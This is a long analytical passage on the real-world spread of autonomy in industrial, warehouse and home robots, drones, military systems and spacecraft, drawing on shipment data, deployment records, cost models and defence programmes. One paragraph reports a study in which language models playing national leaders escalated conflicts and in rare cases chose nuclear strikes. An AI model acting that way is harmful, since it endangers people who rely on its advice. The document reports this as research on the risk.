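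The large majority of industrial robots follow scripted routines or have a person at the controls, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026). An arm that welds the same joint on thousands of car frames can repeat a fixed program because every frame arrives in the same position. Most of Amazon's more than a million warehouse robots also have limited autonomy.

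Service robots do useful jobs for people or equipment, mostly outside manufacturing. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 of them for professional use in 2025, up 24 per cent, according to IFR figures in Vietnam Investment Review's *Professional service robot shipments expand 24 per cent globally* (2026). Nearly half moved goods, and most of the others guided visitors or cleaned floors. Consumers bought another 34.2 million robots, mainly simple household machines. These totals come from a sample of 238 suppliers that changes from year to year, so they probably miss some robots, and the growth rates are approximate.

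### Epoch AI's grades for 14 tasks

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain assessed how well robots could do 14 tasks without human control. They looked for the best robot for each task, whatever its shape, and gave the task one of five grades:

| Grade | Evidence required | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
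| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
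| Production deployment | Robots do commercial work of proven value | Picking and placing varied items; navigating underwater |

All three navigation tasks are in the two highest grades, but only one of the 11 object-handling tasks is. Rivière and Denain explain that navigation tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Warehouse picking is the exception among the handling tasks because it is simple and the owner can design the workplace around the robot.

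The main bottleneck may be getting robots to handle objects and places they weren't trained on. One of Physical Intelligence's robots opened a lock, for example, but it turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its developers had trained it on that lock. A robot that can do only one job is still useful in a factory, but in a home it might need retraining whenever its owner bought new pans.

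The middle grades depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Cleaning a kitchen would have ranked higher if it had meant only loading a dishwasher. The pilot grade for carrying a person combines evidence from several machines, none of which can do the whole job. The grade for furniture assembly, however, would hardly have changed under a different definition, because the best robot only held planks in place while a person drove all the screws.

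The grades also show that recent AI has had little effect so far on commercial robot use. The leading companies working on the hardest household and industrial tasks all start with a large pretrained model, but their robots aren't yet reliable enough to be widely sold or deployed. The tasks robots already do commercially are mostly simpler, and purpose-built systems work well for them.

Household robots have improved since February. Physical Intelligence's π0.7, released in April, tidied unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms, and Generalist reported 99 per cent success on several handling tasks. But robots still fail about 88 per cent of household tasks in Stanford's latest AI Index, according to *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026). None of these results came from a commercial service, so they wouldn't move a household task into either of the two highest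 grades.

Factory trials have also spread. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the Chinese company UBTECH has had humanoids handle, sort, assemble and inspect parts on trial production lines. Sorting is therefore the laboratory task most likely to have reached the pilot grade.

### Why counts of humanoids disagree

Estimates of humanoid shipments in 2025 range from IFR's 7,000 to more than 18,000 from the market-research firm IDC (2026). Two other research firms, Omdia (reported in Exame's *China lidera envios globais de robôs humanoides em 2025*, 2026) and Counterpoint (reported in Robotics & Automation News, 2026), give estimates in between.

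Estimates for the first half of 2026 vary just as widely. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) lists three, and *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives IDC's. The highest comes from an industry body, the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026).

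| Organisation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IFR | about 7,000 | – |
| Omdia | about 13,000 | – |
| Counterpoint | about 16,000 | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | more than 18,000 | nearly 25,000 |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | about 19,100 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | – | more than 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 (Chinese makers only) | – | more than 40,000 |

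Robot height explains part of the gap for 2025. IFR's figure covers only humanoids taller than 140 centimetres, so it excludes the popular G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, which is about 130 centimetres tall. IFR also leaves out consumer and military humanoids, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Both IFR and Omdia include robots on wheels if the upper body looks human, so wheeled robots don't explain the difference between their figures.

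Whether robots are counted when they are built, shipped or sold matters less. Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, so its highest figure is only about 10 per cent above its lowest.

Market-research firms' counts of humanoid robots shipped in early 2026 differ mostly over small manufacturers. According to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1 led by Agibot*, Counterpoint estimates that the market leader, AgiBot, shipped about 9,700 robots and Unitree more than 7,000. That leaves roughly 5,300 for all other makers. TechNode (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global counted 8,400 for AgiBot and 5,900 for Unitree, which leaves 4,800. IDC's figures are about 8,600 and 5,000, which leaves more than 11,000. IDC therefore seems to include many robots that the other two firms omit.

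The Committee of 100's figure is the hardest to assess because the committee didn't explain in its report how it counted shipments. An earlier Chinese report put China's shipments for all of 2025 at about 14,400, but 廖 warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Figures from Counterpoint, IDC and Smart Analytics Global all imply that manufacturers shipped 4,700 to 5,500 humanoid robots in the first half of 2025. By their counts, shipments rose to 3.7 to 5.3 times that level within a year.

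### Robots shipped and robots at work

A shipment shows only that a robot left its manufacturer, but the Committee of 100 cites its shipment figure as evidence that humanoids have entered full-scale use. IFR's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Research institutions bought some, and companies used others to record data for training AI models. Carmakers, among the main early users, typically had fewer than a hundred in a plant.

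IDC found that more than 85 per cent of humanoids deployed in 2025 were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. In the first half of 2026, 69 per cent went to laboratories, classrooms, exhibition stages and government data centres, which are probably places where people record training data. If so, at most about 7,700 of the 25,000 robots in IDC's figures could have started ordinary commercial work. Those robots went to factories, shops, tourist sites and other places, and some were surely for trials.

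An estimate from Smart Analytics Global seems to contradict this. It put industrial and commercial uses at more than 70 per cent of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. The most likely explanation is that "commercial" includes entertainment, since renting out dancing robots is a business. Counterpoint Research describes AgiBot's X2 models as widely used for entertainment in China. It expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment, research and data production over the next five years, which implies that they haven't yet.

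Prices also suggest that most shipped humanoids are not heavy factory machines. IDC's average price was just under $30,000. By comparison, UBTECH earned about 760,000 yuan (more than $100,000) for each of the 1,079 full-size humanoids it sold in 2025, although that revenue includes services.

### Documented work in warehouses and factories

Amazon's Vulcan is one of the strongest examples of a robot that handles varied objects in commercial use. The fixed arm takes items from storage and stows them in compartments, and it can grip a book or a bag of sweets. Rivière and Denain report that it works at close to human speed and calls a person when it can't handle an item.

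Roboticists interviewed about such warehouse systems put their reliability above 99 per cent, and possibly at 99.9 per cent. A system handling 300 items an hour would need help three times an hour at 99 per cent, and about once every three hours at 99.9 per cent.

In laundry, DYNA Robotics has a longer public record than most companies that use general-purpose robot policies. Its system folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99 per cent passed the quality check. In a separate 24-hour run, it folded more than 850 napkins at about 60 per cent of human speed, with a 99.4 per cent success rate and no human intervention. The towel total averages about 2,200 a day, or one every 39 seconds for a single robot running around the clock. Each napkin took about 100 seconds, so DYNA probably used several robots or a much faster system for the towels.

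Towel folding also gives a rough estimate of one service lag. In 2010, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed a robot that could fold towels it had never seen, taking about 25 minutes per towel. DYNA's commercial work followed about 15 years later, a gap close to the 13 years between DARPA's city race and Waymo's public service. Laundries have long had machines that fold towels after a worker feeds them in, so the estimate applies only to robots that can pick up a crumpled towel by themselves.

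Humanoids have done less, and most of the evidence comes from their manufacturers. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent 11 months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts in a welding fixture. They loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. Figure's target was three parts every 84 seconds, or about 129 an hour, so the robots probably spent much of their running time waiting for the production line. The company's targets of more than 99 per cent accuracy and no interventions during a shift are not a full record of results.

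Agility Robotics' humanoid, Digit, does regular, paid work on a small scale, moving plastic totes for the logistics company GXO. It has moved more than 100,000 totes, according to *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026) by New Market Pitch, which sells market research. The contract dates from June 2024, and Agility announced the total in November 2025. Over those 17 months, the whole site averaged about 280 totes per working day, or about one every 100 seconds if the site ran a single eight-hour shift.

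Two Chinese cases involve more delicate jobs. CATL, a battery maker, says its humanoids insert connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99 per cent reliability. The connectors are on cables that twist and sag, so this would be impressive if outsiders confirmed it. In November 2025 AgiBot announced that robots on a pilot line at Longcheer, an electronics manufacturer, could learn new jobs in tens of minutes through reinforcement learning. Learning that fast could make it cheaper to switch products, but the announcement doesn't show how much the robots produce over months of ordinary shifts.

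The companies with the best-documented factory work ship fewer humanoids than the largest suppliers. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, while AgiBot and Unitree each shipped more than 5,000, according to Fortune (2026).

### Robots in homes

Robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers are already common, but they hardly handle any objects. The American company 1X wants to sell a humanoid, Neo, that does a wider range of chores. It costs $20,000, or $500 a month. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it planned for staff to control Neo remotely for chores the robot hadn't learned. Rivière and Denain judged that Neo's plant-watering demonstration did not appear autonomous.

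With a person helping remotely, Neo could be useful to its owner long before it can work alone. Sales figures therefore won't show how well its AI works unless 1X also publishes the share of working hours a person was in control.

A home robot's price is less of an obstacle than its ability. A professional cleaner in the United States costs about $175 a visit on average. If a robot could replace a weekly cleaner completely, the household would recover the robot's $20,000 price in a little over two years. Speed matters less than in a factory, because the owner can go out while the robot works.

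Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for more than six months, but that many unusual situations required teleoperation. One of the robots took about ten times as long as a person to take out a bag of trash.

### Installation, batteries and wear

A company that buys a robot also has to connect it to its computer systems, arrange the workplace, train staff and sometimes remove older equipment. Staples Canada took out the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre to make way for robots, much as factory owners once rebuilt their plants around electric motors.

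Battery life limits legged robots more than wheeled ones. The best four-legged robots run for about two hours, while wheeled robots last 10 to 20 hours but struggle on slopes and rough ground. If a legged robot works for two hours and then charges for one, a factory needs three robots to keep two at work. Swappable batteries would reduce the waiting time, but the factory would have to buy spares.

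A humanoid's hands and wrists wear out because they contain many small moving parts, far more than a simple gripper that does one job. At BMW, Figure found that the forearm was the most common point of hardware failure, partly because constant wrist movement strained the wiring. According to IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026*, humanoids have to compete with conventional automation on maintenance costs, energy use and the time each job takes.

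### Safety near people

Factories have traditionally kept industrial robots behind fences and stopped them when a person entered. A fence can't protect people who work alongside a humanoid. Cutting the robot's power may not make it safe either, because a two-legged robot can fall on someone when its motors stop.

The main international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, was written for machines that stay upright without power. A working group at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has therefore been drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Manufacturers can sell humanoids in the meantime, but factories have less guidance on what counts as safe enough.

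AI makes robots harder to approve. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) argues that AI-driven autonomy complicates testing, validation and human oversight, according to The Robot Report. An inspector can check the path of a robot arm that repeats a fixed program. An arm controlled by a learned policy may move differently whenever the scene changes, so the inspector needs evidence from many situations, as regulators did for driverless cars.

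Amazon avoids much of this problem by running Vulcan in an area without people. Makers of humanoid robots can do the same, but then they lose part of the advantage of a human shape.

### American restrictions on Chinese robots

In late July 2026, the United States banned imports of some Chinese-made humanoid and four-legged robots and related components, citing national security and cybersecurity, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô. A robot with cameras and an internet connection could, for example, send information about a building to its maker.

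The ban's immediate effect on worldwide shipments should be modest. By IDC's count, Chinese companies made 95 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but Chinese customers bought about 78 per cent of them. American laboratories have more to lose, since many use inexpensive Chinese robots. Anthropic's researchers, for example, used Unitree's four-legged Go2. The effect on American manufacturers depends on which components the ban covers, because more expensive motors or sensors would also raise the cost of robots built in the United States.

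### What an hour of robot work costs

Robots work at different speeds, so the cost of running one for an hour can't be compared directly with a wage. A better measure is the cost of a useful hour, meaning the work a person would complete in an hour:

cost per useful hour = yearly cost / (hours run per year × speed relative to a person)

A hypothetical humanoid costs $30,000, close to IDC's average price, plus $60,000 to install. Over a three-year life, that comes to $30,000 a year. Maintenance and electricity add $10,000 a year. The robot runs 16 hours a day for 300 days, or 4,800 hours a year. One remote helper, who costs $30 an hour, looks after ten robots, which adds $3 an hour per robot, or $14,400 a year. The total is $54,400 a year.

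If the robot works at a quarter of human speed, roughly the pace of Figure's humanoid in an hour-long package-sorting demonstration, it does 1,200 useful hours of work a year at about $45 an hour. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|
| Original example | $45 |
| The robot's price falls by half | $41 |
| One helper looks after 20 robots | $39 |
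| Installation costs half as much | $37 |
| The robot works at half of human speed | $23 |
| The robot runs one 8-hour shift, 250 days a year | $92 |

This robot would have to reach about 38 per cent of human speed to compete with a worker who costs $30 an hour. Making it faster helps far more than halving its price. Running it for only one shift doubles the cost. The installation figure is the least certain assumption because it varies widely between sites.

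Better AI could make the robot faster, easier to install and less dependent on human help. But the AI has to be cheap to run. The hypothetical robot costs about $11 for each hour it runs, including the helper. In Robocurve's bottle test, GPT-6 Astra alone cost roughly $190 an hour, even with the improved controls. Until that price falls a long way, a factory that repeats the same job all day will save money with a small policy that runs on the robot itself.

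## Drones and military systems

Factories took more than 60 years to accumulate 5 million industrial robots, while Ukraine's president says his country now makes 10 million drones a year. But most of those drones have a human pilot, and some of the best autonomous drones don't use a language model. The number of drones, their autonomy and their use of general AI models have grown at different speeds, so drone counts alone can't test the sequence claim, which is about AI.

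### Racing against human champions

Drone racing is a public test of autonomous flight against human pilots, who wear goggles that show the view from a camera on the drone (first-person view, or FPV) and steer through a course of gates. In June 2022, five months before the release of ChatGPT, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues raced an autonomous racer called Swift against three human champions. They described Swift in the journal *Nature* in August 2023. The champions practised for a week on a 75-metre course with seven gates, then raced Swift head to head over three laps.

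Swift won 15 of the 25 races, beat each pilot in most of their races, and set the fastest time by half a second. If Swift and the pilots had been equally good, it would still have won 15 or more races about one time in five, so the result is only weak evidence that Swift was better, though it is good evidence that Swift had reached champion level. Eight of its ten losses followed a collision with a gate or the other drone.

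One part of Swift estimated the drone's position from camera images and motion-sensor readings. The other, a small policy with roughly 20,000 adjustable numbers, turned that estimate into flight commands. The image-and-text model in π0.7 is about 200,000 times as large as this policy. Kaufmann's team trained the policy by trial and error in a simulator, using recordings of real flights to correct the simulator's errors. Training took less than an hour on a desktop computer.

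Much of the drone's difficulty lay in estimating its own position. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) describes a separate experiment that month in which another learned policy beat the same three pilots in time trials, but a motion-capture system in the arena gave that policy near-perfect information about its position. Swift carried its own sensors but still relied on the hall looking much as it had during training.

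At a championship in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, each autonomous drone had only one forward-facing camera and limited computing power. A drone from Delft University of Technology beat those of 13 other AI teams and reached 95.8 kilometres an hour, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*. It then defeated three former league champions, the team reports in TU Delft's MAVLab's *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*. A knockout has few races, so it is weaker evidence than Swift's 25 races of who is faster on average. A different team won the event in which several autonomous drones flew at once, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Artificial Intelligence Triumphs in World’s Most Sophisticated Autonomous Drone Race* (2025).

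None of these results needed a language model. *On Your Own* (2025) attributes drones surpassing human champions to controls trained with reinforcement learning, and *SkyDreamer* (2025) uses the same method to train a single policy that flies a drone from camera images. Racing suits a small policy because the gates are familiar and the drone doesn't have to pick anything up. The Delft drone also reverses the usual order of the sequence claim, since ESA (2025) traces the drone's AI to work done a few years earlier by the space agency's research team.

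### Drone production in Ukraine and Russia

Outsiders can't check how many drones either country makes, and both governments have reasons to exaggerate. President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine makes 10 million a year and announced a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). Travis Metz, a US defence official, expected Ukraine to make 6 to 7 million small FPV attack drones in 2026 (HotNews.ro, *Pentagonul recunoaște că SUA se află la ani distanță de capacitatea Ucrainei*). Independent analysts estimate 5 to 6 million air and sea drones, up from about 4 million in 2025 (cited in TechRadar, *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque et veut devenir le premier fabricant mondial*). For 2026, 5 to 7 million therefore seems more reliable than Zelensky's 10 million.

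Estimates for Russia differ even more. Ukraine's defence ministry says Russia plans to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, 3 million more than in 2025, according to Portal Obronny's *Bezzałogowy wyścig zbrojeń. Rosja planuje wyprodukować 7 mln dronów*. TechRadar reports that Ukrainian intelligence puts Russian production at 1.2 to 1.8 million a year.

Ukraine also claims a 1.3 to 1 advantage in the use of attack drones, which makes the low estimate hard to believe. If Ukraine uses most of the 5 to 7 million it makes, Russia would be using roughly 4 to 5 million. This is only a consistency check, because the ratio comes from one side in the war.

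An increase in drone purchases can be mistaken for an increase in production. The figure in *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) is for deliveries to one state agency, which were almost 3.7 times as large as in the same period of 2025. The agency may be buying a larger share of what factories already made.

Small drones make up most of each of these totals. *Russia's secret drone math* (Vivdych, 2026) cites leaked documents describing a plant that could supply bodies for another 28,000 Russian long-range drones a year and raise output by 78 per cent by 2029. These figures imply that Russia started from about 36,000 long-range drones a year, or around 1 per cent of the likely number of small drones.

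### How many drones fly themselves

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine acquired in 2024, or roughly 0.5 per cent, had AI features. These features helped with single functions such as navigation, and people still decided whom or what to attack.

That share has probably risen since then. Ukraine's general staff now names automation as one of its main answers to Russia's plans. But Portal Obronny reports that in 2026 Russia still planned to expand its drone forces from 101,000 to 165,500 people by the end of the year, and had cut operator training from three months to two. Not all of those people are pilots, but Russia would have less need to train operators so quickly if its drones mostly flew themselves.

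Ground robots have also spread. Zelensky said that they carried out more than 22,000 missions at the front in the first three months of 2026, and that Ukrainian forces had captured a Russian position using only drones and ground robots. Both statements show that machines can keep soldiers out of danger, but remotely controlled robots can do this too.

The term "AI-enabled" is a poor measure of autonomy. The US defence department applies it to all the attack drones in its largest purchasing programme, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans Order for 60K More Drones as Drone Dominance Competition Expands*. Many of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a person flies using video from an onboard camera.

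### Why war shortened the lags

In 2022, individual Ukrainian units were improvising with small drones, and in 2024 the number of drones reached about 2 million a year. By comparison, nearly six years after its public launch, Waymo accounted for about one in every 15,000 miles driven in the US.

The drones were cheap because a civilian industry already made most of the parts. *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (Roblin, 2026) reports that Ukraine and Russia build millions of drones a year from inexpensive, mass-produced Chinese components. An infantry unit could also use a drone without changing its whole organisation, and Horowitz's theory predicts that technology spreads fastest in such cases.

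Armies could tolerate failure rates that would shut down a driverless taxi service. If a drone costs c and completes its mission with probability p, each completed mission costs c/p in drones on average. A hypothetical $500 drone that succeeds one time in four therefore costs $2,000 per success, which may still be good value. Its maker also doesn't have to collect 250 million miles of safety evidence before an army can use it.

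The same calculation limits what a buyer will pay for autonomy. Software that doubled that drone's success rate would be worth at most another $500 per drone. A small program that runs on the drone can cost that little, but a frontier model that is expensive to run on every flight probably can't.

Ukrainian units tell manufacturers within days or weeks what failed. Since 2025, they have also been able to earn points for confirmed results and spend them on equipment through a state-run online market, so useful designs attract more orders. Some of the resulting improvements only keep drones effective, because each side keeps finding ways to disrupt the other's.

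War has mainly sped up the spread of piloted drones. Most of these drones still have a human operator, so they haven't reached the end of the service lag.

### American programmes and their deadlines

The United States tried to buy small drones in large numbers without the pressure of a war on the scale of Ukraine's. In August 2023 the deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, announced the Replicator programme to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. By the end of that period it had delivered hundreds, according to press reports.

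Its larger successor, the Drone Dominance Program, has a budget of $1.1 billion and aims to acquire more than 200,000 drones by 2027. Metz's estimate implies that Ukraine produces about 500,000 drones a month, so the American target equals about 12 days of Ukrainian production.

| Programme and milestone | Announced date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator: thousands of systems | August 2025 | Hundreds delivered |
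| Drone Dominance: first order complete | 4.5 months after the order | About 60% delivered after more than 5 months |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft: first flights | Summer 2025 | August and October 2025 |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft: production contracts | About October 2026 | June 2026 |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft: more than 150 bought | End of the decade | Not yet due |

The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program replaces multi-year contracts with competitions, called Gauntlets, held about six months apart. Military operators test the drones, and the companies that perform best receive orders. The drones improved quickly between the first two rounds. In September 2026, all 11 models tested at long range covered the required distance, whereas only 24 per cent had covered a shorter distance in the first round, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for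 Drone Dominance Program*. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from the winners.

Production was slower. On 25 August the programme's tracker listed 22,320 drones ordered in the first round and 13,440 delivered, and only three of the 11 companies had finished. The department says it ordered 30,000, which would make the shortfall larger. Roblin attributes the delay to a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with American restrictions on Chinese suppliers.

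That shortage may worsen before it eases, because the second round had stricter rules. Metz estimated that the vast majority of drones from an earlier phase probably had Chinese motors, which the new rules exclude. American manufacturers are therefore building a parts industry as well as drones, so peacetime bureaucracy doesn't explain all their delays.

A total for "autonomous systems" can also obscure what a programme delivered. The Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems in 2026 to US forces in and around the Middle East, according to *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), reprinted in Seapower Magazine. More than 24,000 of them were defences against drones. About 1,300 were attack drones and just over 100 were uncrewed boats and submarines, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone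 Systems to CENTCOM*.

Reorganisation also takes time. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia followed in November 2025. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* reports that the United States announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 and expects it to be operating by October 2027.

### Uncrewed combat aircraft

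The US Air Force has kept closer to its schedule with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, pilotless jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. General Atomics' version first flew in August 2025, about 15 months after the company got its development contract, and Anduril's followed in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. A crash in early 2026 interrupted tests of the General Atomics model, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de General Atomics et du FQ-44* (2026), but the Air Force still awarded production contracts four months early.

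These dates are for first examples and contracts. Replicator and Drone Dominance fell behind when they had to deliver in quantity, and the Air Force hasn't yet had to do so. In September 2026 it set a goal of at least 500 aircraft by 2032, which *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as an increase over its recent plans.

The US Air Force buys its Collaborative Combat Aircraft and their autonomy software separately. Six companies can compete to supply the software, and the Air Force expects to choose a main provider by summer 2027, a year after ordering the jets, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). None of the six is a leading developer of frontier models. At least one may use such a model in its software, but the choice of suppliers suggests that the Air Force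 doesn't consider general AI essential.

In February the Air Force said it had put government-owned autonomy software on both prototypes, so it could fly the same aircraft with different software and compare the results. If one version used a general-purpose model, the comparison would test coupling directly, though the results may well stay secret.

### Language models in military offices

Language models entered military planning and analysis much sooner than they entered weapons, because officers, like civilian office workers, summarise reports, search documents and write plans. In June 2024, 19 months after ChatGPT's release, the US Air Force opened an experimental chatbot to its staff. In March 2025 the Pentagon hired Scale AI to develop Thunderforge, a system to help commands plan operations. OpenAI won a contract worth up to $200 million that June, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each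 won one of the same size in July.

In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform intended for about 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors, initially with Google's Gemini. This department-wide access came about three years after ChatGPT's release, but access alone doesn't show how many people use the platform or whether it improves their work. The rollout required secure networks and contracts, but not millions of new machines.

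Military advice from a model can still be dangerous. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five language models play the leaders of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and in rare cases chose to use nuclear weapons. The simulations had no human decision-makers and used models that are now old, so they support the case for armed forces testing such systems more strongly than the claim that current ones would start a war.

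Some developers also restrict how armed forces can use their models. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, arguing that frontier models weren't reliable enough. The dispute led to a public break between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

### Rules on human judgement over force

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the defence department issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack. Senior officials must review some kinds of weapon before development starts and again before units receive them.

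The Air Force applies a stricter rule to its uncrewed jets. In a live-fire test in July 2026, the software received the target data and a human operator then authorised the shot, according to Primary Ignition's *Air Force CCA Program Gets Names, Targets 500 Aircraft by 2032* (2026). The Air Force says this authority always stays with a person. If it keeps to that policy, these aircraft will never operate entirely without a human operator, however capable their software becomes, so the absence of fully autonomous weapons would be poor evidence about the limits of AI.

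Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution supporting further talks. The Geneva process works by consensus, so a few opponents can block an agreement that nearly everyone else accepts.

Supporters of a binding treaty argue that a machine can't judge whether an attack is lawful or take responsibility for a mistake. Opponents reply that existing humanitarian law already applies to every weapon and that automation could make some attacks more precise. Disrupted communications pose a harder practical problem. A rule that a person must approve each attack only works while that person can communicate with the machine, so disruptions give armies a reason to automate the decision.

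### Delivery, inspection and American airspace

Civilian drones have spread more slowly than military ones, but regular service began before Waymo's. The American company Zipline started delivering blood to hospitals in Rwanda in October 2016. Its aircraft flew set routes over open country, and staff supervised them from the ground. Zipline says it reached 1 million deliveries in April 2024, after seven and a half years, and 2 million by January 2026, 21 months later. Even during those 21 months, it averaged only about 1,600 deliveries a day across all its countries.

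Inspection flights are harder to count because the utilities, builders and emergency services that make them rarely publish the number. By 2025 American owners had registered more than 400,000 drones for commercial use, but that figure includes drones used for photography and surveying and doesn't show how often they fly. There are better figures for farming, where the manufacturer DJI estimates that about 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide at the end of 2024. Many spray fields along planned routes, with an operator nearby.

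In the United States, drone operators normally have to keep the drone in sight or get special permission. A proposed rule, Part 108, would replace this case-by-case permission with general standards for flights beyond the operator's sight (Ray, 2026, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule*). In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects the biggest effects in emergency response, inspection and logistics.

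The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was due to propose its Part 108 drone rule by September 2024 but did so in August 2025. In June 2025 President Trump had ordered the agency to publish the final version by 1 February 2026, but it missed that date too. A government shutdown delayed the work, and the FAA reopened public comments in January 2026, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. As Congress's deadline of 7 December 2026 approached, the final rule was still under a White House review that had begun on 10 July, AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports.

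The argument is mainly about how drones and crewed aircraft will avoid each other. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position would have to give way to a drone in many areas. Ray reports objections that different rules in different places would cause confusion. A better language model wouldn't settle that dispute, because regulators have to decide which aircraft must carry the equipment and which must give way.

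Rules are only part of the reason drone delivery has grown slowly. Wing, a sister company of Waymo, began deliveries in a Virginia town in 2019 with special permission, so American companies had years to test demand before Part 108. A drone carries only a small load, while a van driver can deliver more than a hundred parcels in one trip.

### Did drones follow robots?

Autonomy came earlier to drones than to most robots that handle objects. Swift matched human champions in drone racing three years before π0.5 tidied kitchens it had never seen, and Zipline had a regular drone delivery service eight years before Agility's Digit began paid work in a warehouse. Conventional factory robots are older, but few are autonomous. Drones had an easier job because they didn't have to grasp anything.

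Researchers demonstrated general AI models on drones and robots at nearly the same time. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft researchers showed ChatGPT writing code that flew a real drone. RT-2 controlled a robot arm that July. Language-model control has since become a larger research field for robots than for drones, probably because a household robot needs general knowledge more often than a drone on a planned route.

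Defence has no single place in the order in which AI spreads. Its offices were only a few years behind private companies in using language models. Ukraine's army was ahead of nearly every civilian industry in buying small drones, but it relied on consumer parts and human pilots. Uncrewed combat jets will come later, mostly because of production and testing. The evidence fits parallel development of robots, drones and weapons much better than a sequence in which robots had to improve first.

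## Spacecraft and rovers

AI software was running a spacecraft in May 1999, 23 years before ChatGPT's release, even though the sequence claim puts space last. One reason engineers started early is that a radio signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock as it drives. Computing power has arrived late, however, and the main processors on deep-space missions often use designs many years older than those in phones.

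### A spacecraft that planned its own work

In 1999 NASA's Ames Research Center and Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) let a program called Remote Agent control the probe Deep Space 1. Operators normally send a spacecraft a list of commands with exact times, but Remote Agent received goals, such as running the engine for at most 12 hours. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) describes the program's three parts. A planner used a model of the spacecraft to turn the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands. A diagnosis program compared the sensor readings with the model and looked for a repair or workaround when they didn't match.

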